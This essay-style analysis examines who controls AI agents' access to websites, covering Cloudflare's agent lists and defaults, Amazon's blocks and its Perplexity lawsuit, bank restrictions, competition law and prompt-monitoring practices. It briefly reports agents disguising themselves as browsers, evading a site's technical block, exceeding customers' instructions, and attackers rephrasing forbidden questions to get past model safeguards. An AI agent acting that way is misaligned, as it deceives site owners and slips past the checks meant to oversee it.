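In August 2025 Cloudflare created a new class for agents that sign their requests. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, to qualify, an agent had to take its instructions mainly from individual users, run on a service that signed its requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first four were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, an open-source agent called Goose from the payments company Block, and two services that rent out browsers for agents to control, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

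Cloudflare's own rentable browser, Browser Rendering, joined the class on the same day. The evidence that this was favouritism is thin. Browser Rendering already signed its requests, and Cloudflare put it in the same class as two of its competitors. Cloudflare also gives it a bot score of 1, which only marks it as automated, and Lee noted that it did not qualify for the Verified list. A fairer complaint is that Cloudflare judged its own product, while Browserbase and Anchor Browser needed a competitor's approval.

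Cloudflare has since merged signed agents into the Verified list, which has become easier for small developers to join. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, so that it would show up in Cloudflare's sampled data. New agents might not have been able to get that much traffic without already being on the list. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, complained that Cloudflare also removed bots that went quiet. The current criteria of honesty and good behaviour do not include a minimum amount of traffic.

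The student could also avoid applying by running her agent in Browserbase's browser, which Cloudflare already recognises. She would then depend on Browserbase keeping its listing and, as with a shared email service, on its other customers behaving well.

### The owner's choice and the default

A shop's owner has the final say over which agents to admit, but Cloudflare's default applies until the owner changes it.

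Suppose 100 shops join Cloudflare. Twenty owners want to refuse agents, twenty want to admit them, and sixty never open the settings page. Agents lose access to 20 shops if the default admits them and 80 if it blocks them. Every owner is free to change the setting in both cases, but Cloudflare decides the outcome at the 60 shops whose owners never do.

In July 2025 Cloudflare became the first internet infrastructure company to block AI crawlers by default, according to Enterprise AI World's *Cloudflare Rolls Out Setting to Automatically Block AI Companies*. Cloudflare (2025) announced that by that September more than 3.8 million domains were using a robots.txt file it managed to refuse AI training.

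Cloudflare does not appear to have published figures on how many customers change a default. The closest data are in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026), which reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% block search. Some of the 17% may have joined after July 2025 and kept the default setting, so the figure does not show how many owners chose to block. The search figure is a little more informative, because Cloudflare admits search crawlers by default and hardly any owners have changed that setting. However, most owners want to appear in search results and would have made the same choice themselves.

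Cloudflare has the data to run a better test, which would compare websites that joined just before a change in the default with those that joined just after. If their settings still differed widely a year later, the default would be the main reason websites have the settings they do.

When Cloudflare announced new defaults in July 2026, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he hoped they would encourage companies to use separate crawlers for search and training (FutureCIO, 2026). The defaults could put pressure on those companies only if many site owners left them in place, so Prince seems to think that many will.

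Default settings now also affect the crawler rules that websites publish. In August 2026 Cloudflare introduced Bot Preference Sync, which writes a site's robots.txt file from its dashboard settings and is on by default for new customers. Lee explains in *Say it once* that some crawlers had used contradictions between a site's file and its actual blocks as an excuse to ignore the file. The new system removes that excuse, but Cloudflare chooses and updates the list of crawlers. Digital Matters' *BotBase* (2026) points out that many sites will publish such a file without anyone having decided to.

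### Cloudflare and Google

Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training. Website owners who want to appear in Google's results therefore have to admit the crawler that also collects their pages for training. The independent developer Simon Willison considers this deeply unfair. It leaves owners without a real choice and puts AI companies that need separate permission to train at a disadvantage.

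Cloudflare tried to use its size to change this. On 1 July 2026 it announced that from 15 September a customer's block on training would also block these mixed crawlers. The change would apply even to customers who had chosen the block when it did not affect Google. Willison wondered whether Cloudflare's influence was "heavy enough" to make Google reconsider.

It was not heavy enough to make Google split its crawler. On 21 August Cloudflare offered to keep admitting mixed crawlers that met four conditions. They had to respect a request in robots.txt not to train on a site, let owners opt out of AI summaries, report which pages they had made available for training, and show publicly that refusing training did not hurt a site's search results. On 15 September it gave the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft a new label, "Accountable". Rijo describes the settings that owners can now choose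 from:

| Setting for AI training | Crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft | Training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Admitted for search, with a request not to train | Blocked |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked, so the site loses search traffic too | Blocked |

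Under "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare blocks OpenAI's training crawler but has to trust Google not to train on what its crawler collects. Microsoft does not expect to honour the new request until early 2027, but its crawler already has the label, so Cloudflare seems to have accepted a promise in place of a working feature. In August, PPC Land reported that no major company offered the page-by-page training reports that Cloudflare was demanding. Less than four weeks later, three companies had qualified for the label, possibly because they had introduced the reports in the meantime.

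This leniency is reasonable, since website owners would lose visitors if Cloudflare blocked Bing. But it shows that Cloudflare's rules are partly negotiable, at least for companies whose traffic its customers need. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the result as a shared model with the three companies. A small search engine with one mixed crawler would have much less bargaining power.

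Cloudflare may still have improved Google's behaviour, though it is hard to say by how much. Google introduced an opt-out from AI summaries on 3 June, before Cloudflare made its demands and on the same day that the British competition regulator imposed a binding requirement on Google. The regulator probably deserves more of the credit for the opt-out.

### The critics' case

Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, object that Cloudflare updates its blocklist "periodically and unilaterally" with no public oversight. They accept that abusive crawlers are a real problem for small publishers, but want to replace one company's list with a standard that many organisations agree on. Their argument about the list does not depend on their exaggerated claim that over 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots. That figure is Cloudflare's share of a market,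 and the same article puts its share of all websites at about 20%.

They also worry that Cloudflare might block a competitor of one of its partners. That risk has grown with the company's product range. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) describes a new Cloudflare browser for agents, called Kitesurf, as well as a search service for agents and wallets they can pay with. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) describes a service that lets website owners charge visitors for any page, dataset or software tool behind Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare therefore screens agents for websites, sells services to agents' developers, and hopes to handle payments between the two.

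Cloudflare has mixed incentives when it screens AI agents. Admitting more agents could bring in more payments, while blocking them could make websites' pages easier to sell. It could also gain by treating agents that use its own browser slightly better than others. No published evidence shows that it has done so, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

Nemethi's criticism is more moderate. He thinks signatures are the right basis for identifying agents, and that vetting keeps the Verified label useful to paying customers. But if websites widely accept only one company's label, new and unusual agents, such as the student's, start at a disadvantage.

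Some critics have a commercial interest in weaker screening. Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* accuses Cloudflare of wanting to be a toll booth for public information. Bright Data sells tools for collecting data from websites, and the same article promises customers that their data will keep flowing "regardless of the attempts to block". It advises publishers who want privacy to put their pages behind a login, which would make the web less open for people as well as bots. Its complaint about concentration may still be right, and Hogg and Hwang, who don't sell tools for getting around the blocks, make the same complaint.

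### Open standards and other lists

Cloudflare replies that it builds on open standards, that website owners make the decisions, and that its own products get "no privileged path". Galilee and colleagues call Cloudflare "one option, not the whole stack". They also describe Private Access Control Tokens, a planned alternative to developer lists. A website that already knows a customer, perhaps from past purchases, would give her an anonymous token that her agent could show at other sites. This could help the student's customers even if nobody had heard of the student, although it would favour people with a long shopping history.

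The most direct answer to the critics is a registry that anyone can create. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes a plain text file listing the addresses where agents publish their keys. A university could list research agents, and a website could import that list along with several others. The file could sit on any public server or be sent as an email attachment. Cloudflare predicted that websites would rely on third parties to curate these lists, and that a common format would let websites move their settings to a competing intermediary.

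Cloudflare names Vercel, Shopify and Visa among the companies that have implemented the shared signatures. Amazon's firewall also accepts them, and a smaller company, Edge, sells a tool that checks them. So the student needs only one signing system to identify her agent to several competing intermediaries. However, Edge calls adoption "early and uneven" and notes that Google signs the requests of its AI browsing agent but not those of its search crawler.

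Shared lists have not made the same progress. Cloudflare publishes one through Radar, its public data service, and has released sample code that lets a web server import several, but as of early December 2026 no independent registry of agents' keys appears to be widely used. The idea is realistic, since volunteers already maintain popular lists of internet addresses and robots.txt rules. But those lists mostly help site owners recognise or refuse known bots. Vouching for an unknown agent is harder for a volunteer who can't see its traffic, and a mistake could give a thief access to an online shop.

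A common format could spread Cloudflare's influence. Owners of small websites that do not use Cloudflare can import its registry for free, and many might prefer that to compiling their own. The student would then need Cloudflare's approval even at sites that have never used Cloudflare. The format will reduce Cloudflare's power only if websites use lists that sometimes differ from Cloudflare's.

### Applying the three tests

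Cloudflare has substantial gatekeeping power over small developers and much less over Google. A student building a shopping agent can still reach the roughly three-quarters of websites that do not use Cloudflare, and she can rent a browser that Cloudflare recognises to reach the rest. But her customer may want to buy from a particular shop that uses Cloudflare, and renting a browser makes her dependent on another company. Google is in a stronger position because websites would disappear from its search results if Cloudflare blocked its crawler, and Google could wait for their owners to complain.

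Cloudflare also has wide discretion, because it judges whether an agent behaves well and which category the agent belongs in. It changed its treatment of mixed crawlers twice in the eleven weeks after its July announcement. Cloudflare also said in July that new websites would block agents on pages with ads, but in August Lee wrote that new customers would start with no blocks unless they said they earned money from advertising, in which case the default would block only training. This change helps the student, though Cloudflare could reverse it just as easily. In late September, part of its documentation still described the July rules.

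According to PPC Land, Cloudflare used its discretion in 2025 to remove the AI search company Perplexity from the Verified list, after documenting undeclared crawlers that presented themselves as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare published its reasons, and deception is a sensible ground for removal. But Lee and Becker acknowledge how much a removal can hurt, calling the loss of trusted status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". They also concede that a system built on trust may not work for people who cannot safely be identifiable.

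Website owners can overrule Cloudflare, but if they make a special arrangement with one company and want robots.txt to reflect that arrangement, they have to switch off Bot Preference Sync and edit the file themselves. A large retailer with technical staff can do this easily, but the owner of a small shop is unlikely to do it for an unknown student.

Appeals have improved but remain weak. In October 2026, developers had to contact Cloudflare's support staff to find out why it had rejected their applications. By November they could read the reason in their dashboard, which makes it easier to correct a mistake and reapply. But Cloudflare had also added a rule that lets it revoke the Verified status of all of an organisation's bots, either for repeated violations or because one bot broke the policy while another complied. Its policy offers no outside review and sets no deadline for a decision.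 If the student does win, the correction should at least reach every site that uses the list.

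## Telling a security block from a commercial one

Cloudflare screens agents for other companies' websites. In the autumn of 2026, several large companies also blocked agents from their own sites, often citing security. Many also stood to lose money, because a shopper who sends an agent sees no advertisements and doesn't browse other products. Outsiders can rarely prove which motive mattered more, but they can check whether a rule fits the danger the company describes.

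### Four tests for a block

Suppose the owner of a kettle shop refuses all outside AI agents, saying they put customers' accounts at risk. If her own AI shopping assistant logs in to the same accounts and places the same orders, banning only outside agents looks like protection from competition. But some difference in treatment is reasonable, because she can inspect and repair her own assistant.

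It also matters whether payment lifts the block. Thieves can pay fees, so a fee by itself does not improve security. A paid contract might help if it identifies the agent's developer and makes the developer liable for losses.

The most informative test is whether a narrower measure would deal with the stated risk. A site owner who fears stolen passwords could require access tokens that permit only certain actions, and one who fears mistaken orders could ask customers to confirm each purchase. Sites that could not tell a popular agent's users apart had to block them all or put up with any who caused trouble. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now act against a single account behind a shared agent, using a code called a Hashed User ID. Where the agent's developer supplies that code, a total ban is harder to justify.

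A published reason is the weakest evidence that a block is for security, because any company can write "security" in a press release. But outsiders can't judge whether a narrower measure would prevent the danger until the owner names it.

### Amazon and Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on the evening of 20 September 2026, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency.

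*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) details Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods because they go into secure storage. Both claims about credentials could be true, since an agent may use a stored password without being able to read it.

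Muse's failure to identify itself is a good reason to refuse it, because a site cannot apply narrower measures to a visitor it does not recognise. But Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse entirely, which goes well beyond asking Muse to identify itself. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes The Verge as saying that users report xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent from the company Instinct cannot use Amazon either. OpenAI signs the requests from its cloud browser, and if Dots signs its requests too, anonymity cannot be Amazon's only objection.

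Amazon also runs its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys other brands' goods from their websites. Amazon's spokesperson told Bloomberg that such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Early in 2026, small retailers complained because Amazon had listed their products without asking them. Amazon let them opt out, whereas Meta did not give Amazon that option.

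Some of Amazon's complaints have little to do with security. Constantin recounts the company's objection that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its shopping pages. Agents also ignore advertisements, from which Amazon earned about $56 billion in 2024. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) treats the dispute as one over who owns the customer relationship and how money will change hands.

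The block therefore combines a real security complaint with a broader rule that protects Amazon's business. If Amazon offered to admit any agent that identified itself and used a limited token, that would be good evidence that it cared mainly about security.

### The banks

JPMorgan Chase has a stronger case. On an earnings call on 13 October, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let just any outside agent into customers' accounts (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which summarises an Engadget article, the finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents move money by using shared passwords and reading the screen, and called these methods unsafe.

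Reports disagree about how much JPMorgan blocks. The Verge says that JPMorgan and the broker Charles Schwab are blocking agents from accounts, while EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes controls on certain services that share credentials. EconoTimes' description fits Barnum's explanation better. If it is right, JPMorgan's measure is already fairly narrow, because the bank objects to a way of logging in and could still admit agents that use a safer one.

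The danger is also greater at a bank than at a shop, because a customer can return an unwanted purchase but may never recover a mistaken transfer. There is little direct evidence of harm so far. Axios reported that some agents appeared to have exceeded customers' instructions, but EconoTimes notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this.

JPMorgan has a commercial interest too. In 2025 it persuaded the main data aggregators, which fetch account information for budgeting and payment apps, to pay for access. If agents have to use a similar paid channel, the student with the shopping agent may not be able to afford the safe route. The closer the fee is to the cost of running the channel, the more it would suggest that the requirement is for security rather than revenue.

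Schwab has also cited security but given less public detail, so its block is harder to assess. Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, describes similar restrictions. A customer whose bank refuses her agent can switch banks, but that won't help if every bank has the same policy.

### Yelp, Delta and accidental blocks

Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (The Verge), suggests that this may be "a price list, not a principle", and the fact that admission depends on payment supports that reading. The rule may still be fair, because people visit Yelp for its reviews, and an agent that collects them without showing anyone an advertisement takes most of what Yelp has to sell. For a developer who cannot afford the licence, however,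 the rule has the same effect as a ban.

Delta's position is less clear. The Verge says the airline is "preventing" agents from booking tickets. According to InternetUA's summary of an Engadget article, Delta told TechCrunch only that it had no integration for bookings through outside agents, and did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any. Both accounts seem to rest on the same TechCrunch report, so other writers repeating The Verge's version adds no evidence for it. The second account is more cautious and safer to rely on. Not building a connection for agents is a different decision from detecting and blocking them.

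Some blocks are accidental. Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, yet its site asked Muse to prove that it was human. Walmart said it had not designed those checks to stop the agent. Ordinary bot defences are designed to detect software, which includes agents like Muse. Some users say that Cars.com and Amtrak have stopped working with their agents. The cause could be a new policy, a stricter filter or a fault.

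Whether a block is intentional affects the remedy, even if it may not matter to a customer whose agent fails to buy a kettle. Walmart has a reason to fix a mistake that costs it sales, whereas Amazon would learn from a complaint about Muse only that its deliberate block is working. If a site learns of an accidental block and leaves it in place for months, it is reasonable to treat the block as deliberate.

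### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's separate lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent into a website whose owner refuses it. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegations that it added a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that evaded it.

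On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity in a letter of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. It alleged that Perplexity's Comet had entered protected computers without authorisation and put customers' data at risk. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity replied that an assistant has the same permissions as the user who sends it.

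The trial court provisionally rejected Perplexity's argument. On 9 March 2026 it ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). Amazon relied on a 2016 case, Facebook v. Power Ventures. The appeals court in that case held that a platform could revoke a company's access even though users had willingly given the company their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

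The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on 17 March (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeal turned on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the technical facts that the judges relied on:

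1. The user's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions about where to go next.
4. The user's browser carries out the instructions.

On this account, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

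Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The main dispute was still undecided in early November, and there appears to have been no later ruling.

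### Whether a user's permission is enough

The ruling makes it harder for Amazon to use two hacking laws against the maker of an agent that runs on a shopper's own machine, but Amazon remains free to block the agent by technical means. The judges said in a footnote that Amazon can also still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. Rijo's statement that websites now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar" could therefore give the wrong impression.

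A customer's permission may therefore protect an agent's developer from a hacking claim even if the store still blocks the agent. It may also shift the legal risk to the customer. If she is the one accessing Amazon, she is also the one breaking its terms, and Amazon could close her account or possibly sue her. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments follow McCarthy's article, warns that people could accidentally get into serious legal trouble if they had to check every website's terms before visiting.

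Where the agent runs could also change the result. OpenAI's cloud browser contacts a shop from OpenAI's servers, so a court might find that OpenAI, as well as the customer, had accessed the shop, which would make the case more like Power Ventures. The judges limited their decision to the evidence before them, so Amazon could also revive its hacking claim against Perplexity if it proved that Perplexity's servers did contact its own. The student can reduce her legal risk by writing an agent that runs on her customers' laptops, though a large developer can better afford a lawsuit to find out what the law allows.

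Goldman observes that websites need the power to refuse visitors in order to fend off attacks, but that they will claim more of it than they need. Courts have so far decided who may enter a website, not whether the website has a good reason to keep them out. A company could lose a hacking case over a sensible security rule and win a contract case over a rule that only protects its advertising.

### Which companies become the gatekeepers

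The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, argues in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. Colville, who co-wrote it, summarises the argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (2026). Developers want people to use a single assistant for shopping, travel, news and dealings with government. Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect their assistants to products that people already use and promote the assistants through those products. Colville lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft.

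A newcomer with an equally good agent would have no Android or Gmail to offer it through. Once a few agents dominated, their owners could charge merchants high commissions, favour advertisers and use personal data to work out the most each customer would pay. Colville accepts that these risks are lower where people can easily switch agents. His argument about distribution is persuasive, because existing products can give an agent millions of users before they have compared it with the alternatives. His argument that agent makers will abuse their position is more of a forecast, since the main consumer agents only came out in mid-2026.

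Others worry more about the makers of the leading agents than about today's platforms, including companies such as OpenAI that do not own a phone system or a marketplace. In *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper*, Sine (2026) warns that businesses may compete for placement inside a handful of AI systems, as they once competed for shelf space in grocery stores. He proposes an open directory, modelled on the domain name system, through which any agent could find any business. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and would be well placed to sell entries in such a directory.

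On this view, websites need a right to refuse agents. If most customers shopped through Muse, the threat to turn Muse away would be a shop's best protection against a 30% commission. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, and the comparison supports her. Some delivery apps used to list restaurants without their agreement, and customers blamed the restaurants for cold food and wrong menus. Since 2021, California has required the apps to get a restaurant's agreement first.

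However, a right to refuse is worth far more to a large site than to a small one. Ginzburg (2026) warns in *If you block an AI agent* that agents silently stop sending customers to sites that turn them away. Ginzburg runs an AI company, but the warning is realistic for a kettle shop with a hundred competitors. Amazon can take the risk because many shoppers will go there anyway. Websites have the same problem with Google's crawler, which few can risk blocking.

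Refusals also hurt small developers more than large ones. After Amazon shut Muse out, Meta made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy. The student has no comparable way to replace Amazon. A general right to refuse agents would therefore help the largest sites most and do the most harm to the smallest developers, while a general duty to admit agents would leave small shops unable to refuse Meta. It makes more sense to let small sites refuse any agent and to require dominant sites to justify their refusals.

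### What competition law can do

Competition law already works roughly this way, since it places extra duties on companies with market power. But American law imposes few such duties when these companies refuse to deal with a rival. The Supreme Court held in Verizon v. Trinko (2004) that even a monopolist is generally free to choose its trading partners, with narrow exceptions. Meta would probably struggle to win an antitrust case over Muse, and the student would have trouble paying for one.

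The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further. It sets rules in advance for very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", a legal label narrower than gatekeeping power in general. Amazon's marketplace has been covered since 2023. The Act requires Amazon to give customers, and anyone they authorise, continuous, real-time access to the data those customers generate there. A European customer could therefore have her agent fetch her order history, but it is much less clear that the Act obliges Amazon to let the agent place an order.

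The Act's rules for phones come closer to the tests for a commercial block. The owner of a designated operating system must give rivals free access to the features its own services use. It may restrict that access to protect the system's integrity, but it must justify any restriction as strictly necessary and proportionate. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do so that rival AI services can use Android's features as effectively as Google's own Gemini does.

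The Act can also cover virtual assistants, but only once the Commission has designated them. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper when, among other conditions, its service has had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for three years. An agent released in 2026 could not meet that condition before 2029, although the Commission can investigate and designate a company sooner.

Regulators have already used ordinary competition law to challenge one block on AI assistants. In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude rival general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, saying they strained its systems. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated. In February 2026, the European Commission sent Meta formal objections and said it intended to impose interim measures. The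 next month, Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee.

Meta's policy does badly on the tests because it exempted Meta's own assistant, it could be lifted for a fee, and a message limit would have dealt with the strain. The case also shows that interim orders can make competition law useful to small developers. The Italian authority acted within about ten weeks of Meta's announcement, whereas an ordinary antitrust case can outlast a start-up's money. But authorities choose their cases, and they are more likely to notice a ban that affects every AI company than one student's failure to reach one shop.

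### A common standard

Some of the companies involved are trying to settle the matter among themselves. Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others have begun work on an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a TechCrunch article. A separate coalition, whose members Rijo describes as unnamed, is taking the question of agent identity to the IETF.

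A standard way for agents to identify themselves could prevent many accidental blocks. If Muse could identify itself to Walmart in a format Walmart's defences recognised, it would not have to imitate a person and then fail a bot test. The standard could also give shops a safer way to take orders than letting an agent type in a customer's password.

A standard would do less to prevent deliberate blocks, because a shop that recognises an agent can still refuse it. Amazon is not among the companies that ClawBeat names, and no format will make it admit Muse. A standard could at least require sites to give a reason for each refusal, such as "unknown developer", "unsafe login" or "licence required". Developers could then tell whether a block was a fault or a policy, and regulators could compare the reasons a site gives rivals with how it treats its own agent.

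Stripe and OpenAI published a standard for purchases by AI agents in 2025, and Google announced another in January 2026 with partners including Shopify and Walmart. If each large agent maker backs its own format, the student may have to support them all. A single standard would save her that work, but the large companies that write it could add a certification fee or an insurance requirement that they can easily meet and she cannot.

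## Monitoring and mistaken exclusion

A website that admits outside agents still has to tell a thief's agent from a customer's. To do so, the site or its security supplier collects information about everyone who visits, and it will misjudge some of them. Legitimate visitors therefore lose privacy and risk being turned away by mistake. Reducing one of these harms tends to increase the other, because a defender that knows less about its visitors usually makes more mistakes about them.

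### What a defender looks at

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What else it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Request patterns, such as how fast a visitor opens pages | The website and its network intermediary | What the visitor reads, and when |
| Device fingerprint, a set of details about a browser and the machine it runs on | The website's bot-detection supplier | Language, rough location, and whether the same device has come back |
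| Prompts and outputs | The AI developer | Anything the customer discusses, including illnesses and business plans |
| Account history | The shop or developer that runs the account | Habits over months or years |

*FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan et al., 2024) examined the fingerprints that two bot detectors collect. DataDome, a commercial service, and BotD, a tool from the company Fingerprint, both read details such as a browser's plugins and preferred languages. DataDome also reads cookies and records where and when the visitor moves the mouse.

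The researchers bought traffic from 20 services that sell automated visits and sent it to a test website. DataDome recognised 55% of the requests as automated and BotD 47%. Checking each fingerprint for contradictions, such as an iPhone with 32 processor cores, raised the detection rates to 77% and 71%.

These checks can also catch innocent people. One of the listed contradictions is an internet address in the German state of Saxony combined with a clock set to Los Angeles time. A Californian visiting Dresden would match it if she hadn't changed her laptop's clock.

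Venugopalan and colleagues argue that bot detection threatens privacy less than advertising does, because a detector only has to decide whether a visitor is a bot, while an advertiser wants to recognise each person. But they accept that a detector could become a threat to privacy if it collected more details or used hardware identifiers that a visitor cannot change.

### Thirty days of prompts

An AI developer can see much more than a website can. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days. The rule affected businesses that had been using Claude under "zero data retention" agreements, but not people on consumer plans, whose conversations the company already kept.

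Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. Any one version might look like an odd query, and a monitor that discards each request after checking it cannot compare it with the others.

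By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. A log records each time they do, and they cannot alter it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If a business uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the data stays in that cloud.

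Many large customers still objected. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, but the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the conversation behind it. The exception is images flagged as possible child abuse, which the company still keeps and reviews.

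Anthropic followed in September with a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic still runs the detection, but the customer can store the data in its own cloud account, and alerts go to the customer's staff. This suits a bank worried about stolen passwords or a runaway agent. It would be much less useful against a customer planning an attack, though a large bank is unlikely to do that.

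Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum of 30 days' data retention for six models, including Fable 5.2, which was added in November. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change, which the article links to pressure from businesses. Only eligible organisations can get zero retention while they wait for the new system, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention, according to its *Your data*.

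Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Students with personal subscriptions had no such influence, and Anthropic still keeps their prompts. Like Google and Cloudflare, Anthropic made concessions to the companies whose business it most wanted.

### The argument for watching everyone

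Anthropic stores conversations with its models. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers whether a state might need to watch everything its citizens do.

Bostrom imagines that somebody discovers an easy way to destroy a city using glass, metal and batteries. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. States could not keep such common materials from them. Censorship might delay the spread of the method, but somebody else could rediscover it. The remaining option is for states to watch people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack.

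Bostrom describes a hypothetical "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send a continuous recording to AI systems, which would pass anything suspicious to a human officer. If the tag cost $140 per person a year, supplying the whole world would take less than 1% of global income. Bostrom adds that such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only days of warning, so a state that wanted this protection would have to build it in advance.

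*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* rightly objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but Bostrom has a good reply. Nobody knows how destructive a future invention might be, and if one person could destroy everything, even a handful who wanted to would be too many. He estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk from this kind of invention by only 5% or 10%.

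Bostrom leaves the overall balance of arguments open and does not conclude that states should build the system. He warns that keeping one on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He later told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

His argument is also limited to acts that nearly everyone condemns and that could devastate civilisation. It gives some support to an AI developer that searches prompts for attempts to make biological weapons, but almost none to a shop that records customers' mouse movements to catch people who copy its prices.

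### When monitoring finds a second use

Critics of surveillance doubt that monitoring would stay within those limits. Fourteen security researchers made this objection in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), after Apple announced in August 2021 that it would check photos on customers' phones for known images of child abuse. They call the technique client-side scanning because it searches a person's own device before encryption can protect the contents.

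Such a scanner reduces each photo to a short code and compares that code with a list of codes from forbidden images. The comparison works the same way whatever those images show, so if a government had the code for a protest photo added to the list, every phone would search for that photo too. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because they can't legally hold the original abuse images they would need to check what the codes stand for.

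Abelson and colleagues write that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." They point out that the European Union was already asking for scanning that covered terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. Their clearest precedent is Green Dam, a program that China required on all new personal computers from 2009. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. A bug let any website its users visited take control of their computers.

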